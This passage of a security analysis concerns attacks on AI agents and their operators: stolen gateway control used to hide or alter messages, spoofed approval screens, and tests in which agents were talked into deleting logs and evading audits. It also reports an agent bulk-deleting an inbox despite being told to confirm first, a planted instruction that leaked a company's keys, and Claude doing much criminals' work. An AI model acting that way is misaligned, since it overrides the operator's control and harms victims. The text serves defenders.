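A daily detector can also miss the theft altogether, as it does on one day in 20 in this example. The first detector would miss the theft only if it missed all 20 malicious calls. That would be practically impossible if its mistakes were independent, but a detector that misses one of a thief's requests will often miss similar ones too.

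The assumed 95% catch rate is also optimistic for the daily detector. The thief's 20 calls are only 0.4% of an average agent's daily total, so the day as a whole may look ordinary if he takes small amounts of data. If the daily detector caught him only half the time, about one alarm in five would still be true, but he would have an even chance of going unnoticed on any given day.

A company could use more than one unit, reviewing each agent's day as a whole and also setting an immediate alarm for a few actions that its agents almost never perform, such as exporting every support case. The alarm would produce few false positives if those actions are rare, and it could go off while the export was still running. A thief who copied the same cases a few at a time wouldn't trigger it, so the company would still need the daily review to detect the theft.

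## Changing what the operator sees

An operator who relies on her agent for news of her accounts will hear of an alarm about a theft from the agent, and a thief who controls the gateway may be able to keep it from her. This was one of O'Reilly's four harms. In remarks quoted by Krebs on Security, he reasoned that whoever controls "the agent's perception layer" can manipulate what the human sees.

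An attacker who controls the gateway can change anything that reaches the operator through it, but can't change what her bank's website shows her or stop a colleague from calling her. How much this protects her depends on how often she uses such sources, and people run agents partly to use them less.

### Four ways to mislead the operator

In an earlier example, a thief wrote to a bookkeeper from the operator's account and asked him to send a supplier's payment to a different bank account. Suppose the bookkeeper writes back to ask whether the new account number is right. A thief who controls the gateway can keep the operator in the dark in four ways:

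- He can withhold the message. The gateway receives the bookkeeper's question but doesn't pass it to the model or show it on the screen.
- He can alter an answer. The operator asks whether the bookkeeper has written, and the model replies that he has a question about an account number. The gateway replaces this with "He says the payment will go out today."
- He can misdescribe a request for approval. The screen shows a payment to the supplier's usual account, but the operator's click approves a payment to the thief's.
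- He can remove records and warnings. The gateway hides the bank's email about a new payee, and the thief deletes his own instructions from the agent's transcript.

| Effect | Access the thief needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Message withheld | Control of the gateway, to hide it on the agent's screen; a token that can delete or move mail, to hide it in the mailbox itself | The operator opens her mail app and the message is still there, or the sender calls her |
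| Answer altered | Control of the gateway, or of a router that carries the model's answers | She opens the original email or file |
| Approval request misdescribed | Control of the program that writes the request | A separate device shows her the real action, and she reads it |
| Record or warning removed | Permission to change the agent's logs, or the mailbox that receives the warnings | The service or another system has kept its own record |

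If the thief hides the bookkeeper's question on the agent's screen and also deletes it from the mailbox, the operator's mail app won't show it either. She can then learn of it only if the bookkeeper calls or she checks the mail service's records, which may list the deletion.

An operator who reads the agent's reports on another device can still be shown false ones. Many OpenClaw operators get the reports in a chat app, which delivers whatever the gateway sends. If the agent reports through a bot account, a thief may not need the gateway. With a copy of the bot's token, he can send false reports in the agent's name and, on some chat services, edit reports the bot has already sent.

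Even a gateway that no one has tampered with leaves out part of the agent's record. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the full record contains the agent's tool calls, their results and its intermediate reasoning. How much of this the user sees depends on the gateway, the chat service and the chosen level of detail. An operator who has never seen the tool calls won't notice when the thief hides one.

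An attacker can also deceive the agent so that it unknowingly misleads the operator. The security company Preamble demonstrated an attack on the connection between Claude's desktop program and its browser extension. According to Preamble's *ToolJack*, someone who controls that connection can feed the agent invented material while it works. The agent's report to the operator would then be false but match the agent's transcript, so comparing the two would not expose the deception.

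### Is there a documented case?

There seems to be no published case of an attacker taking over an agent and filtering what its operator saw, but attackers have looked for the necessary access. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that the first probes of Pillar Security's decoy gateway arrived within minutes, and that the more sophisticated visitors ignored the model and tried to get past the gateway's login.

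The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. A victim who doesn't notice anything wrong won't file a report, and an investigator who later finds a compromised gateway may not be able to reconstruct what it displayed.

The thieves in the documented cases also had less reason to filter what the operator saw. Those who took over Claude accounts in August wanted free usage, and the group that exploited Drift copied data in bulk. Filtering is more useful to a thief who wants to stay for weeks, or whose fraud will fail if the operator reads a particular reply. Criminals who steal salaries face this second problem and have solved it without using agents.

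### Mailbox rules in payroll fraud

A mailbox rule is an instruction to a mail service to move, delete or mark certain messages automatically. Most people use rules to sort newsletters. Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes a group that used them to steal from employees in Canada:

1. The group got a fake Microsoft 365 sign-in page to the top of search results, probably through advertising or by manipulating the rankings. When someone signed in there, the group captured the session token that Microsoft issued.
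2. With the token, it searched the employer's internal pages for the people who handle pay.
3. It created a rule that moved any email containing "direct deposit" or "bank" to a folder where the victim wouldn't see it.
4. It wrote to the human resources department from the victim's account, under the subject "Question about direct deposit".
5. In one case, the department replied with instructions for changing the bank details. The rule hid the reply from the victim, and the group followed the instructions in Workday, the employer's payroll system. The victim's pay went to the group's account.

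Microsoft reports that one person suffered a direct loss. It also found that the group renewed its stolen sessions at about 5 a.m. local time, when the real user was unlikely to sign in again and invalidate the token.

This is the closest precedent for O'Reilly's claim, because the thieves used a stolen token both to impersonate someone and to hide the replies. They hid the replies with an ordinary mailbox feature and did not need to control the victim's mail program.

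Another group, Storm-2657, used email rules to suppress warnings. In the first half of 2025 it broke into staff accounts at American universities and changed where Workday sent the employees' salaries. Workday emails employees when their bank details change, so the group first created rules that deleted or hid those emails. Microsoft notes that some of the rules had only punctuation marks for names, perhaps so that anyone reading the list would overlook them.

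But the rules didn't affect the services' own records. The mail service logged the creation of each rule, and Workday logged the change of bank account. In one example, the two entries were from the same day. Each entry looks harmless alone, since people often create rules and change banks. Microsoft says that only comparing both services' records reveals this kind of fraud.

Other attackers have used mail rules to hide emails from the people who might catch them. *Hide Artifacts* (2021), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a general catalogue of attack methods, says that the group FIN4 automatically deleted emails containing words such as "hacked" and "malware". Scattered Spider set up rules in the mailboxes of a victim's security staff to delete emails from security companies. Some mail systems also let an administrator set a rule for the whole organisation, so a thief with an administrator's account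 could hide emails about a subject from everyone.

A compromised gateway could do more than a rule in some ways and less in others:

| | Mailbox rule | Compromised gateway |
|---|---|---|
| How it selects messages | Usually by sender or keyword | By any test, including a language model's judgement of the meaning |
| What it can do to them | Move, delete or mark them | Hide or rewrite them |
| Where the operator is deceived | In every app that opens the mailbox | Only where she relies on the agent |
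| Services covered | Email | Every service the agent reports on |
| Evidence left | A rule in the mailbox settings and an entry in the provider's log | Changes on a machine the thief controls |

A keyword rule also misses messages that use different words. If the human resources department had written about "your new account details" without either keyword, the victim would have seen the email. A language model could catch that message too. An operator worried about a stolen mail token can check her mailbox rules in a minute or two, but a gateway controlled by a thief has no equivalent list she can trust.

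### False readings in industrial plants

People who run power stations and waterworks also depend on screens, because they can't watch every pump and valve directly. MITRE ATT&CK's *Denial of View* covers attacks that stop status messages from reaching these operators. MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers false readings, which are often more dangerous than missing ones because operators may respond with commands that cause damage.

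Withholding messages from an agent's operator may be harder to notice than withholding readings from an industrial plant's operator. Lost readings can themselves be a warning, because a display that stops updating looks broken, but an inbox with one email missing looks normal.

The best-known example of false readings is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that attacked the controllers of industrial machinery. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Stuxnet* (2020), the malware recorded a controller's incoming readings once a second for 21 seconds. It then replayed them to the operators while it sent new instructions to the drives that set the speed of the motors. It also intercepted requests to read the controller's program and altered them to conceal its own code, so an engineer who inspected the controller through the usual software would not have seen that code.

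Replaying a short recording can fool operators in a plant because a machine that runs steadily produces much the same readings all day. An AI agent's operator would soon notice if she received yesterday's emails again. A thief would have to let most of her messages through, change the few that matter, and answer her follow-up questions consistently. This takes more work than a replay, though a language model could do much of it.

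Attackers were still falsifying plant displays in 2026. FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory last updated in July, describes attacks on government facilities, waterworks and energy companies since at least March. The attackers connected to misconfigured controllers over the internet with the manufacturers' own programming software. They changed the data on operators' displays and disabled the logic for alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being warned. At one site they kept the instructions for ordinary operation but overrode those that maintained safe limits, so the plant would have appeared to work as usual. Some victims suffered interruptions and financial losses.

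In these attacks, as in the Clawdbot exposure, the way in was a control system that its owner had left open to the internet. The attacks also show that attackers will falsify what an operator sees when they have a reason to. But they involved machinery, and they don't show how well the same trick would work on someone reading an agent's account of her correspondence.

### Hiding traces in chats and logs

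A spy who only wants to read someone's messages has to hide the signs that he is reading them, not the messages themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group that did this on WhatsApp. The group, which used Claude in its operations, linked its own browsers to victims' accounts as companion devices, using the feature that lets people read WhatsApp on a laptop as well as a phone. It then exported Russian- and Ukrainian-language conversations in bulk. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

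The group's software suppressed read receipts, which tell a sender when someone has opened a message. Otherwise a contact might have noticed that an official appeared to have read a message in the middle of the night, and might have asked about it. The victims still saw all their messages, unaltered. WhatsApp also lists linked devices in the phone's settings, where a victim could have found the extra one.

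These accounts belonged to people, not agents, and the group couldn't control what the victims' phones displayed. But OpenClaw also connects to WhatsApp as a linked device, so an operator who checks her list of linked devices expects an unfamiliar-looking entry and might mistake a thief's device for her agent.

The same group also used malware that froze security updates on Windows computers. Without those updates, a victim's security software could not have recognised newly identified malware, so it would have shown no warning for the group to hide.

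#### Tests of log tampering

An agent's log may be no more reliable than its answers, even though it is the obvious place to check when those answers seem wrong. In May 2026 Pirch and colleagues tested this on four agents: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a version designed for security; Nanobot, a deliberately small one; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. They ran each agent in its own virtual machine and reset it to a clean state before every test.

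In one test, a person who was allowed to chat with the agent gave it a secret, which the agent's software wrote to the log. The person then asked the agent to delete that part of the log. In another test, the researchers used a malicious add-on skill to try to defeat the agent's own security audit.

| Test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting log contents | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
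| Evading the security audit | Succeeded | Not applicable | Not applicable | Succeeded |

Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts, so the table doesn't show how reliably each attack works. They mainly used Qwen3.5, an open model. When they repeated the tests on OpenClaw with two Gemini models and GPT-5.5, the audit attack worked every time, and the deletion failed only with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

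The attackers in these tests held no stolen credentials and had to persuade the agent to delete its own records. A thief who controls the gateway could usually edit the files himself, so a model that refuses such requests would give little protection against him. The study supports the claim that an attacker can remove records, but it excluded attacks on the agents' web control pages, so it didn't test whether he can change what the operator sees on the screen.

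The researchers used a monitor in the computer's operating system to record events as they occurred, rather than relying on the agents' reports, partly because an agent might later undo its actions. They recommend that agents keep logs that let software add entries but not change existing ones, as many operating systems do. This works only if the thief doesn't also control the system that enforces the restriction. Salesforce's logs survived the Drift thefts because Salesforce itself kept them.

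### Checking through an independent channel

An independent channel lets the operator check events without going through the agent. The operator might check an email on the mail provider's own website, or confirm a payment by calling the bookkeeper. MITRE's catalogue recommends the same protection for industrial plants, where staff can use a separate line of communication to confirm what the main display shows.

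An independent channel protects the operator only when she uses it. Suppose a thief begins hiding messages today, and on each day there is a 10% chance that the operator checks. The chance that she doesn't check on a given day is 90%. If the days are independent, the chance that she hasn't checked even once in 14 days is 0.9 multiplied by itself 14 times:

0.9^14 ≈ 0.23

So even after two weeks there is a 23% chance that she has noticed nothing.

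This calculation assumes that every check reveals the deception, but she may check and see nothing wrong. If a check reveals the deception only half the time, her daily chance of finding it falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance that she has noticed nothing after 14 days is 0.95^14, or about 49%.

| Days since the deception began | Nothing noticed, if every check reveals it | Nothing noticed, if half of them do | Nothing noticed, if none do |
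|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 48% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 | 23% | 49% | 100% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 100% |

The outcome in the last column is a real possibility. If the thief has created a mailbox rule, the operator can open her inbox on her phone every morning and never see the hidden reply. Her phone works independently of the agent, but it shows the same mailbox that the thief has changed. She may also look in the wrong place, such as her email when the thief has hidden a WhatsApp message. A missing message is also hard to notice unless she was expecting it. A check works best when she has a specific question, such as whether the bookkeeper has paid the supplier and into which account.

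A theft in April 2026 shows how an attacker can prepare for checks. The victim, KelpDAO, was a cryptocurrency service that let users move tokens between blockchains. Before it released tokens on one blockchain, an automated verifier had to confirm the transfer by querying several servers about activity on the other. Some of these servers belonged to LayerZero, the company that ran the verifier.

The attacker began on 6 March by tricking a LayerZero developer and stealing session keys, then used the keys to reach the company's servers and change a running program. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement*, a compromised server then sent false information only to the verifier and accurate information everywhere else, including to the company's own monitoring tools. The verifier also consulted servers outside the company, so the attacker added a denial-of-service attack, which overloads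 computers to make them unavailable. On 18 April the attacker took about $292 million, LayerZero reports. The malicious program was designed to delete itself and the local logs afterwards.

In this case the attacker deceived a program rather than a person, and no AI agent was involved, but a thief who controls a gateway could use the same method. If a company's security team used its own account to ask the agent about the bookkeeper's messages, the thief could have the gateway return accurate answers to the team while still sending false ones to the operator. To detect this, the team would have to compare what the operator saw on her screen with what was in the mailbox.

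The calculation also assumes that the chance of a check each day is independent of earlier days. An operator who was too busy to check last week is probably still busy this week, so the true chance of a long gap is higher than calculated. A fixed schedule avoids this problem. Checking every tenth day takes about as much work as in the example, but no deception that a check would reveal can last more than ten days. That is still far too slow to stop a payment, so the operator would need to check large payments individually before they go out.

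### Approving a request the attacker wrote

Many agents ask for approval before they send money, delete files or run commands. Sometimes this safeguard is only an instruction to the model. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting her inbox in bulk anyway. Krebs on Security reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. No attacker was involved, and she could see on the screen what the agent was doing. If an attacker had falsified the screen, she might not have known to stop the agent.

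Approval is firmer when the gateway's software enforces it, because the model can't skip it. But a thief who controls the gateway can turn the requirement off or supply the approval himself. He needs the operator only when something outside the gateway requires her consent, such as a bank that requires a code from her phone or a signing key on a separate device. He can then get her to approve his action by describing it as something else.

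An attacker who controls the software that asks the operator for approval can show her one action and have her click approve another. For example, the screen might say "Pay the supplier £4,000, usual account" while the click approves a transfer to the attacker. The bank receives valid consent from the right person and can't tell what her screen showed. The operator can't detect the fraud by reading more carefully, because the text on the screen contains no error.

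A thief who controls the gateway has more power over what the operator sees than one who controls a router. A compromised gateway can show her the model's original command and run a different one. If a router alters a tool call, an honest gateway can still show her the altered command.

The February 2025 theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows that several approvals can fail together. At least three people had to sign any transfer out of Bybit's cold wallet, which stored cryptocurrency offline. They prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers changed the code behind that page. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet.

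Suppose each of the three signers would miss one fraud in ten when the screen is accurate. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same fraud only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). This protection disappears if all three read the same false page, because none of them can see anything suspicious, and neither could a fourth signer. Extra approvers are much less useful against false information they all get from one source than against one person's carelessness or dishonesty.

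Bybit's signers had another source, the hardware device they signed with, but they approved the transaction without verifying its full details there, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Such a device helps only if it shows the real action in terms the signer can understand, and if the signer reads them. Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start agreeing without looking. An operator who confirms forty harmless actions a day will probably not read the next one closely, even if the screen shows it accurately.

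The operator can check a payment separately in the bank's own app if it shows the recipient's account number and the amount as the bank received them. She also has to know the supplier's correct account number from somewhere other than the agent, because if she asks the agent to confirm it, the thief can give her his own account number.

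## Attacks on other organisations and bills run up on stolen AI accounts

The operator is often not the last victim of a theft from her agent. Suppose she runs a small firm that builds websites, and a thief copies her agent's keys. He can go on from there in three ways:

- **Keys in messages and files.** He searches her mail and finds an old message in which a client sent her the password to an online shop's database. He can now read the shop's orders, although he never broke into the shop.
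- **Keys to customers' systems.** Her firm maintains forty clients' websites, and the agent holds a key to each. He can change all forty.
- **The model API key.** He has a language model search the stolen mail for more passwords and help him attack another firm. The operator gets the bill.

The first way depends on people leaving keys where a thief will look, and many do. The group behind the Salesloft Drift thefts searched its victims' support cases for them. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked keys, looked at files on public GitHub pages that tell agents how to connect to their tools. It found 24,008 different secrets and confirmed that 2,117, or about 9%, still worked. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GitGuardian also found 474 leaked keys for GitHub Apps (programs with their own access to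 GitHub) that GitHub still accepted, some with administrator rights. People are probably even less careful with keys in private mailboxes and chats than in public files.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

In a breach disclosed in April 2026, attackers started with an agent's stolen token and eventually obtained the secrets of companies that had never used the agent. The agent belonged to Context.ai, which had released an AI office product in June 2025 that allowed users to let agents act for them in other applications. The companies were customers of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications.

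1. In about February 2026, an infostealer called Lumma infected Context.ai, according to the security company Trend Micro. Neither Context.ai nor Vercel mentions malware in its own statement.
2. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that it stopped the intrusion, hired the investigators CrowdStrike, told one customer and closed the environment. Only in April did it learn that the intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens as well.
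3. One of those users was a Vercel employee, who had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. The intruder apparently used that employee's token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.
4. The intruder took over the employee's Google account, and through it the employee's Vercel account, according to Vercel (2026).
5. From there the intruder reached Vercel's internal systems, listed customers' environment variables and decrypted some of them. An environment variable is a setting that a program reads when it runs, and it is often a password or a key.

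Neither company explains how a token for Google's services gave the intruder control of the employee's Vercel account. An intruder who can read someone's email can sometimes get into that person's other accounts through login links sent there, but it is a guess that this happened here.

Vercel calls the stolen variables "non-sensitive" because customers hadn't marked them as sensitive, a setting that stops anyone from reading a variable's value later. The variables could still contain secrets, so Vercel told customers to treat any API keys, database passwords and signing keys among them as exposed. It also warned that deleting a Vercel project doesn't help, because a stolen database password still opens the database.

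Each company points to the other's part in the breach. Context.ai says that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's settings appear to have let one employee grant broad permissions. Vercel says that the attack started with a small outside tool whose compromise may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations. Both claims are probably right. The employee could not have granted the permissions if Vercel's administrators had blocked unapproved applications, and the permissions would have done no harm without the theft at Context.ai.

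Context.ai's closure of the Amazon environment in March kept the intruder out of it but didn't disable the tokens already copied, because Google decides whether to accept them. The affected users didn't know to end the connection. Neither statement gives the date the intruder first used the employee's token, so it is unclear whether a warning in March would have come in time.

Vercel first said that a "limited subset" of its customers was affected. After searching its logs more widely, it found a small number of additional affected accounts, and some others that intruders had compromised separately. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it, without saying how many customers were affected or whether anyone had used their secrets.

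### Attackers' agents that look for keys

Vercel called its intruder "highly sophisticated" because of how quickly they worked. By the autumn, attackers had AI agents that could do much of this work.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets*, published on 5 November 2026, describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security with AI agents, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses its secret to log in to a company's tenant, the company's own area of Microsoft's cloud, without an employee present, so an intruder who copies the secret isn't asked for a code from anyone's phone. Once the attackers had control of an application, their agents used its permissions inside the victims' tenants.

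*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports further Microsoft findings that, from 28 October, a single network address used valid application credentials to sign in to multiple tenants. In one case, a single leaked secret let the attackers take credentials and data from the victim's storage and its key vaults, where companies keep their most important secrets, and run up usage of the victim's Azure AI services.

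In one intrusion, the agent began taking data from a key vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub, according to *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by GitGuardian in Help Net Security. Some of the agent's requests failed because they were written for the wrong version of the service, but it corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later. This is one case, and perhaps Microsoft's most striking one. But if five minutes is sometimes enough, an owner who notices a leaked key the next morning may be much too late to prevent the theft.

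The method is spreading. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the developer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies remained, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have misused it, including Salt Typhoon. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, listed fast decisions, quick correction of failed requests, and use of newly discovered credentials as common marks of an attacking agent.

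#### One key for every customer

In October, attackers used ARTEX with a supplier's credential. ConnectWise sells a backup service for Microsoft 365, and its backup application needs access to each customer's tenant. According to Fernando's *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know* (2026), most software companies connect to all their customers with one application and one credential. With that design, a thief has to copy only one credential, whereas Drift used separate tokens.

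Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the group reached more than 2,250 tenants, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute.

It is less clear how many it entered:

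| Source | Number of tenants | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | More than 2,250 | Tenants where the group tried to sign in |
| FBI | More than 2,250 | Tenants to which the compromise "enabled access" |
| Huntress, a security company | 173 | Tenants with a confirmed sign-in |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) shows that Microsoft was counting attempts, so the FBI's wording may go too far. Huntress's figure, which Fernando cites, is better read as a minimum because one security company is unlikely to see every victim. The 173 tenants therefore don't mean that only 8% of the attempts worked.

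The group also changed application credentials in some tenants. EconoTimes reports concern that the changes could let it keep access after a customer disconnects the backup service. A supplier can't undo such changes by replacing its own stolen key, because they were made in the customers' tenants.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In September 2026, Anthropic described several sets of attackers who had used Claude and whom it suspected of being ShinyHunters affiliates. Because they were misusing its own product, Anthropic could see what they asked Claude to do, which is more than most victims know. But it doesn't name the victims, so outsiders can't check most of the details. It also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches such people, though much of its report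 is unflattering because it shows Claude doing a large part of the attackers' work.

One French-speaking affiliate used one system to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for credentials that developers had left inside, and another to collect GitHub access tokens. Most of the confirmed break-ins linked to him started with a credential from one of these two collections. He could see which credentials worked and attack their owners, so he didn't need to choose victims in advance.

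Another affiliate specialised in attacking suppliers. In one attack, carried out almost entirely by AI agents, it broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's cloud from the software's store of user sessions. The tokens came from over 40 companies' tenants, and the affiliate gathered them in about 34 hours.

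These figures measure different things. The 200 customers lost data that the supplier held. The tokens could have let the attackers into the 40 companies' own systems, which the supplier didn't control, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the tokens the attackers used.

In a separate case, attackers exploited a flaw in a software supplier's website and took data from thousands of its customers. Claude helped them create powerful tokens and build tools for copying data from many customers at once. In another intrusion, attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

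The affiliates also used their access to create new keys in the victims' accounts, so that they could still get in if a victim replaced the stolen key.

### Working on someone else's key

The affiliates stole keys for AI models from several of the companies they attacked. Over roughly three weeks, they used one of the keys to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity service for cryptocurrency users and continue an attack on a non-profit organisation. The French-speaking affiliate also did development work on his online shop for stolen payment cards. The key's owner may have had no connection with any of these targets.

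Anthropic reports that other groups worked in the same way. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in the system that an AI company used to run automated evaluations, and the system revealed the company's keys for several model providers. He then used the stolen keys instead of his own to continue attacking the company and others. He later used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in four days to try to access an unreleased Claude model, but he did not succeed.

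A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, relying entirely on stolen keys. He found the keys in software packages that their owners had published, and switched between them so that his requests would blend in with the owners'. He copied about 140,000 records from one political campaigning service, including some that showed people's political opinions.

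An attacker can resell a stolen model key or use it to do his own work at the owner's expense. Using it also hides his identity from the model provider, whose records show the owner as the customer. The retail chain he attacks never receives the key, so its records show whatever network address and login he used there. The provider might suspend the owner's account for attacks she knew nothing about, and her agent would stop working.

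Attackers also don't need stolen keys for these attacks. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly ran it with cheap Chinese models that rarely refused requests. Removing every stolen key from the market would make attacks somewhat more expensive and easier to trace, but wouldn't stop them.

### Three bills

Okta cites three recent cases in which the theft of AI usage was expensive:

| Victim, as Okta describes it | Amount | Cause that Okta gives |
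|---|---|---|
| An organisation | Nearly $1 million | AI theft, with no further details |
| An AI testing organisation | $600,000 in AI credits | A stolen API key |
| A software architect | $25,000 | AI theft, with no further details |

All three cases trace back to one sentence from Okta, which names neither the victims nor their AI providers, so we have only Okta's word for the amounts. Okta also doesn't say whether the victims had to pay. A provider may cancel a bill, and the testing organisation may have paid much less than $600,000 for its credits if the provider gave it some of them for research. The three cases show how large a loss can be, but not how large it usually is, because people seldom write about small losses.

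Amounts like these are at least plausible. Unlike the Claude subscriptions that thieves drained in August 2026, an API key normally charges for each use, and some owners set no limit. If a thief used $50 worth an hour, day and night, for the three weeks that the ShinyHunters affiliates used their key, the bill would come to $25,200:

$50 × 24 hours × 21 days = $25,200

To reach $1 million in the same time, he would have to run up about $2,000 an hour. One person could do that with many agents at once, but resale is another explanation. Anthropic describes resellers who supply cheap access to AI models and replace each stolen key when its allowance runs out. With resale, hundreds of strangers may be running up charges on a single key.

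Some of those customers are victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted access to Claude. It passed its customers' requests to a different model and used its software to steal their real Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers.

### Who bears the loss

When a thief uses a stolen key to an AI model, the owner gets the bill first. If the provider refunds the owner, as Anthropic did for the charges it identified in August, the provider bears the computing cost instead. Either way, the loss falls on the owner or the provider, who have a contract with each other and both know the amount.

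The theft of private data affects more people than the AI bill does. Suppose a firm runs an agent that answers patients' emails for dentists, and a thief copies the agent's model key and its mail token. The thief uses the key to run up a $10,000 AI bill for the firm, and the token to copy messages from 3,000 patients.

| | AI usage | Patients' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses | The firm, or the provider if it gives a refund | The patients, the dentists and the firm |
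| How the loss comes to light | The firm sees the charge | Somebody searches the mail service's logs, or the thief publishes the messages |
| Size of the loss | $10,000 at the provider's prices | Nobody can put a figure on it |
| What can be put right | The provider can cancel all or part of the bill | The firm can replace any passwords in the messages, but can't get the copies back |

The patients didn't choose the agent, and most will never have heard of the firm. The firm may have to compensate them and may lose the dentists as customers. But it may avoid both unless the thief publishes the messages or a patient traces a later fraud back to the firm.

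This affects what companies protect, because a firm that considers only its own losses has a stronger reason to prevent a $10,000 bill than to prevent a theft that mainly hurts other people. If the firm only disputed the unexpected charge and replaced the model key, the thief would still have a working mail token.

Vercel's customers had to replace keys because a Vercel employee had tried another company's product. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. According to Anthropic, the attackers put the data on a public website to press the company into paying. A bank can issue a new payment card, but a national identity number is much harder to change, and the company can't make people who downloaded the data delete their copies.

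## Limiting the damage and recovering

An operator can limit in advance how much access a thief would get and how long it would last. She can't make theft impossible, because her agent needs working credentials and malware on the same computer can usually copy them. The available defences reduce different harms, and none gives complete protection.

| Harm | Defences that reduce it | What they don't stop |
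|---|---|---|
| Posing as the operator with a copied key | Narrow permissions, short-lived tokens, tokens bound to a device | Actions within the permissions, or through the agent itself |
| Running up bills | Spending caps | Charges below the cap, and theft of data |
| Taking data out through the agent | Limits on where data may go | Secrets inside permitted messages, and copied tokens used elsewhere |
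| Inserting commands through a router | Command filters, routers in secure hardware | Commands that the filter permits, and false notes in the agent's memory |
| Changing what the operator sees | Records the agent can't alter | The deception itself, until someone reads the records |

### Limiting what a copied key can do

The simplest defence is to give each credential fewer permissions. An agent that only summarises mail, for example, can work with a read-only token. A thief who copied that token could read the operator's mail but not email her bookkeeper from her account.

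Using separate agents helps when one agent would otherwise combine dangerous jobs. Suppose a single agent researches suppliers on the web and pays the operator's bills. An attacker can use a malicious web page to try to make it send a payment, and its mail and payment credentials are in the same folder. If two agents do these jobs on separate machines, a thief who takes over the research agent finds no payment credentials. Two agents on the same computer give much less protection, since one infostealer can copy both sets of keys. The separation also weakens if the paying agent acts on notes from the research agent, because a thief can put false instructions in those notes.

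#### How long a stolen token works

A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it. If an access token lasts one hour and a thief copies it 40 minutes after the service issued it, he can use it for at most 20 minutes.

A refresh token lasts much longer than an access token. Suppose a thief copies a new refresh token, valid for 90 days, on day 0. If the operator discovers the theft on day 10 and revokes the token on day 11, the thief has had access for 11 days.

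| What the thief copied | What ends his access | Time he has |
|---|---|---|
| Access token valid for one hour | Expiry | At most 1 hour |
| Refresh token valid for 90 days, revoked on day 11 | Revocation | 11 days |
| The same refresh token, if nobody finds the theft | Expiry | 90 days |
| Refresh token valid for 7 days, revoked on day 11 | Expiry | 7 days |

A 30-day refresh token would have made no difference in this example, because the operator revoked the token on day 11. A seven-day token would have ended the attacker's access four days sooner, but the operator would have had to reconnect the agent every week. Finding the theft sooner would help without that inconvenience.

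These figures are simplified. After someone revokes a refresh token, some services accept the last access token until it expires, which could give a thief up to another hour. Some also issue a new refresh token whenever a program uses the old one, so a thief might keep access past day 90.

How long an attacker has access is also a poor measure of the damage. The intruder at Cloudflare exported the support cases in just over three minutes, so a one-hour token would have been enough for the export. It would not have lasted through the five days of exploration beforehand, so the intruder would have had to steal a new token for each visit.

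#### Tokens that work only with a private key

A service can also tie a token to a private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, has a standard for doing this with OAuth tokens, RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, September 2023). Under DPoP, a program proves that it holds a particular private key when it uses an access or refresh token.

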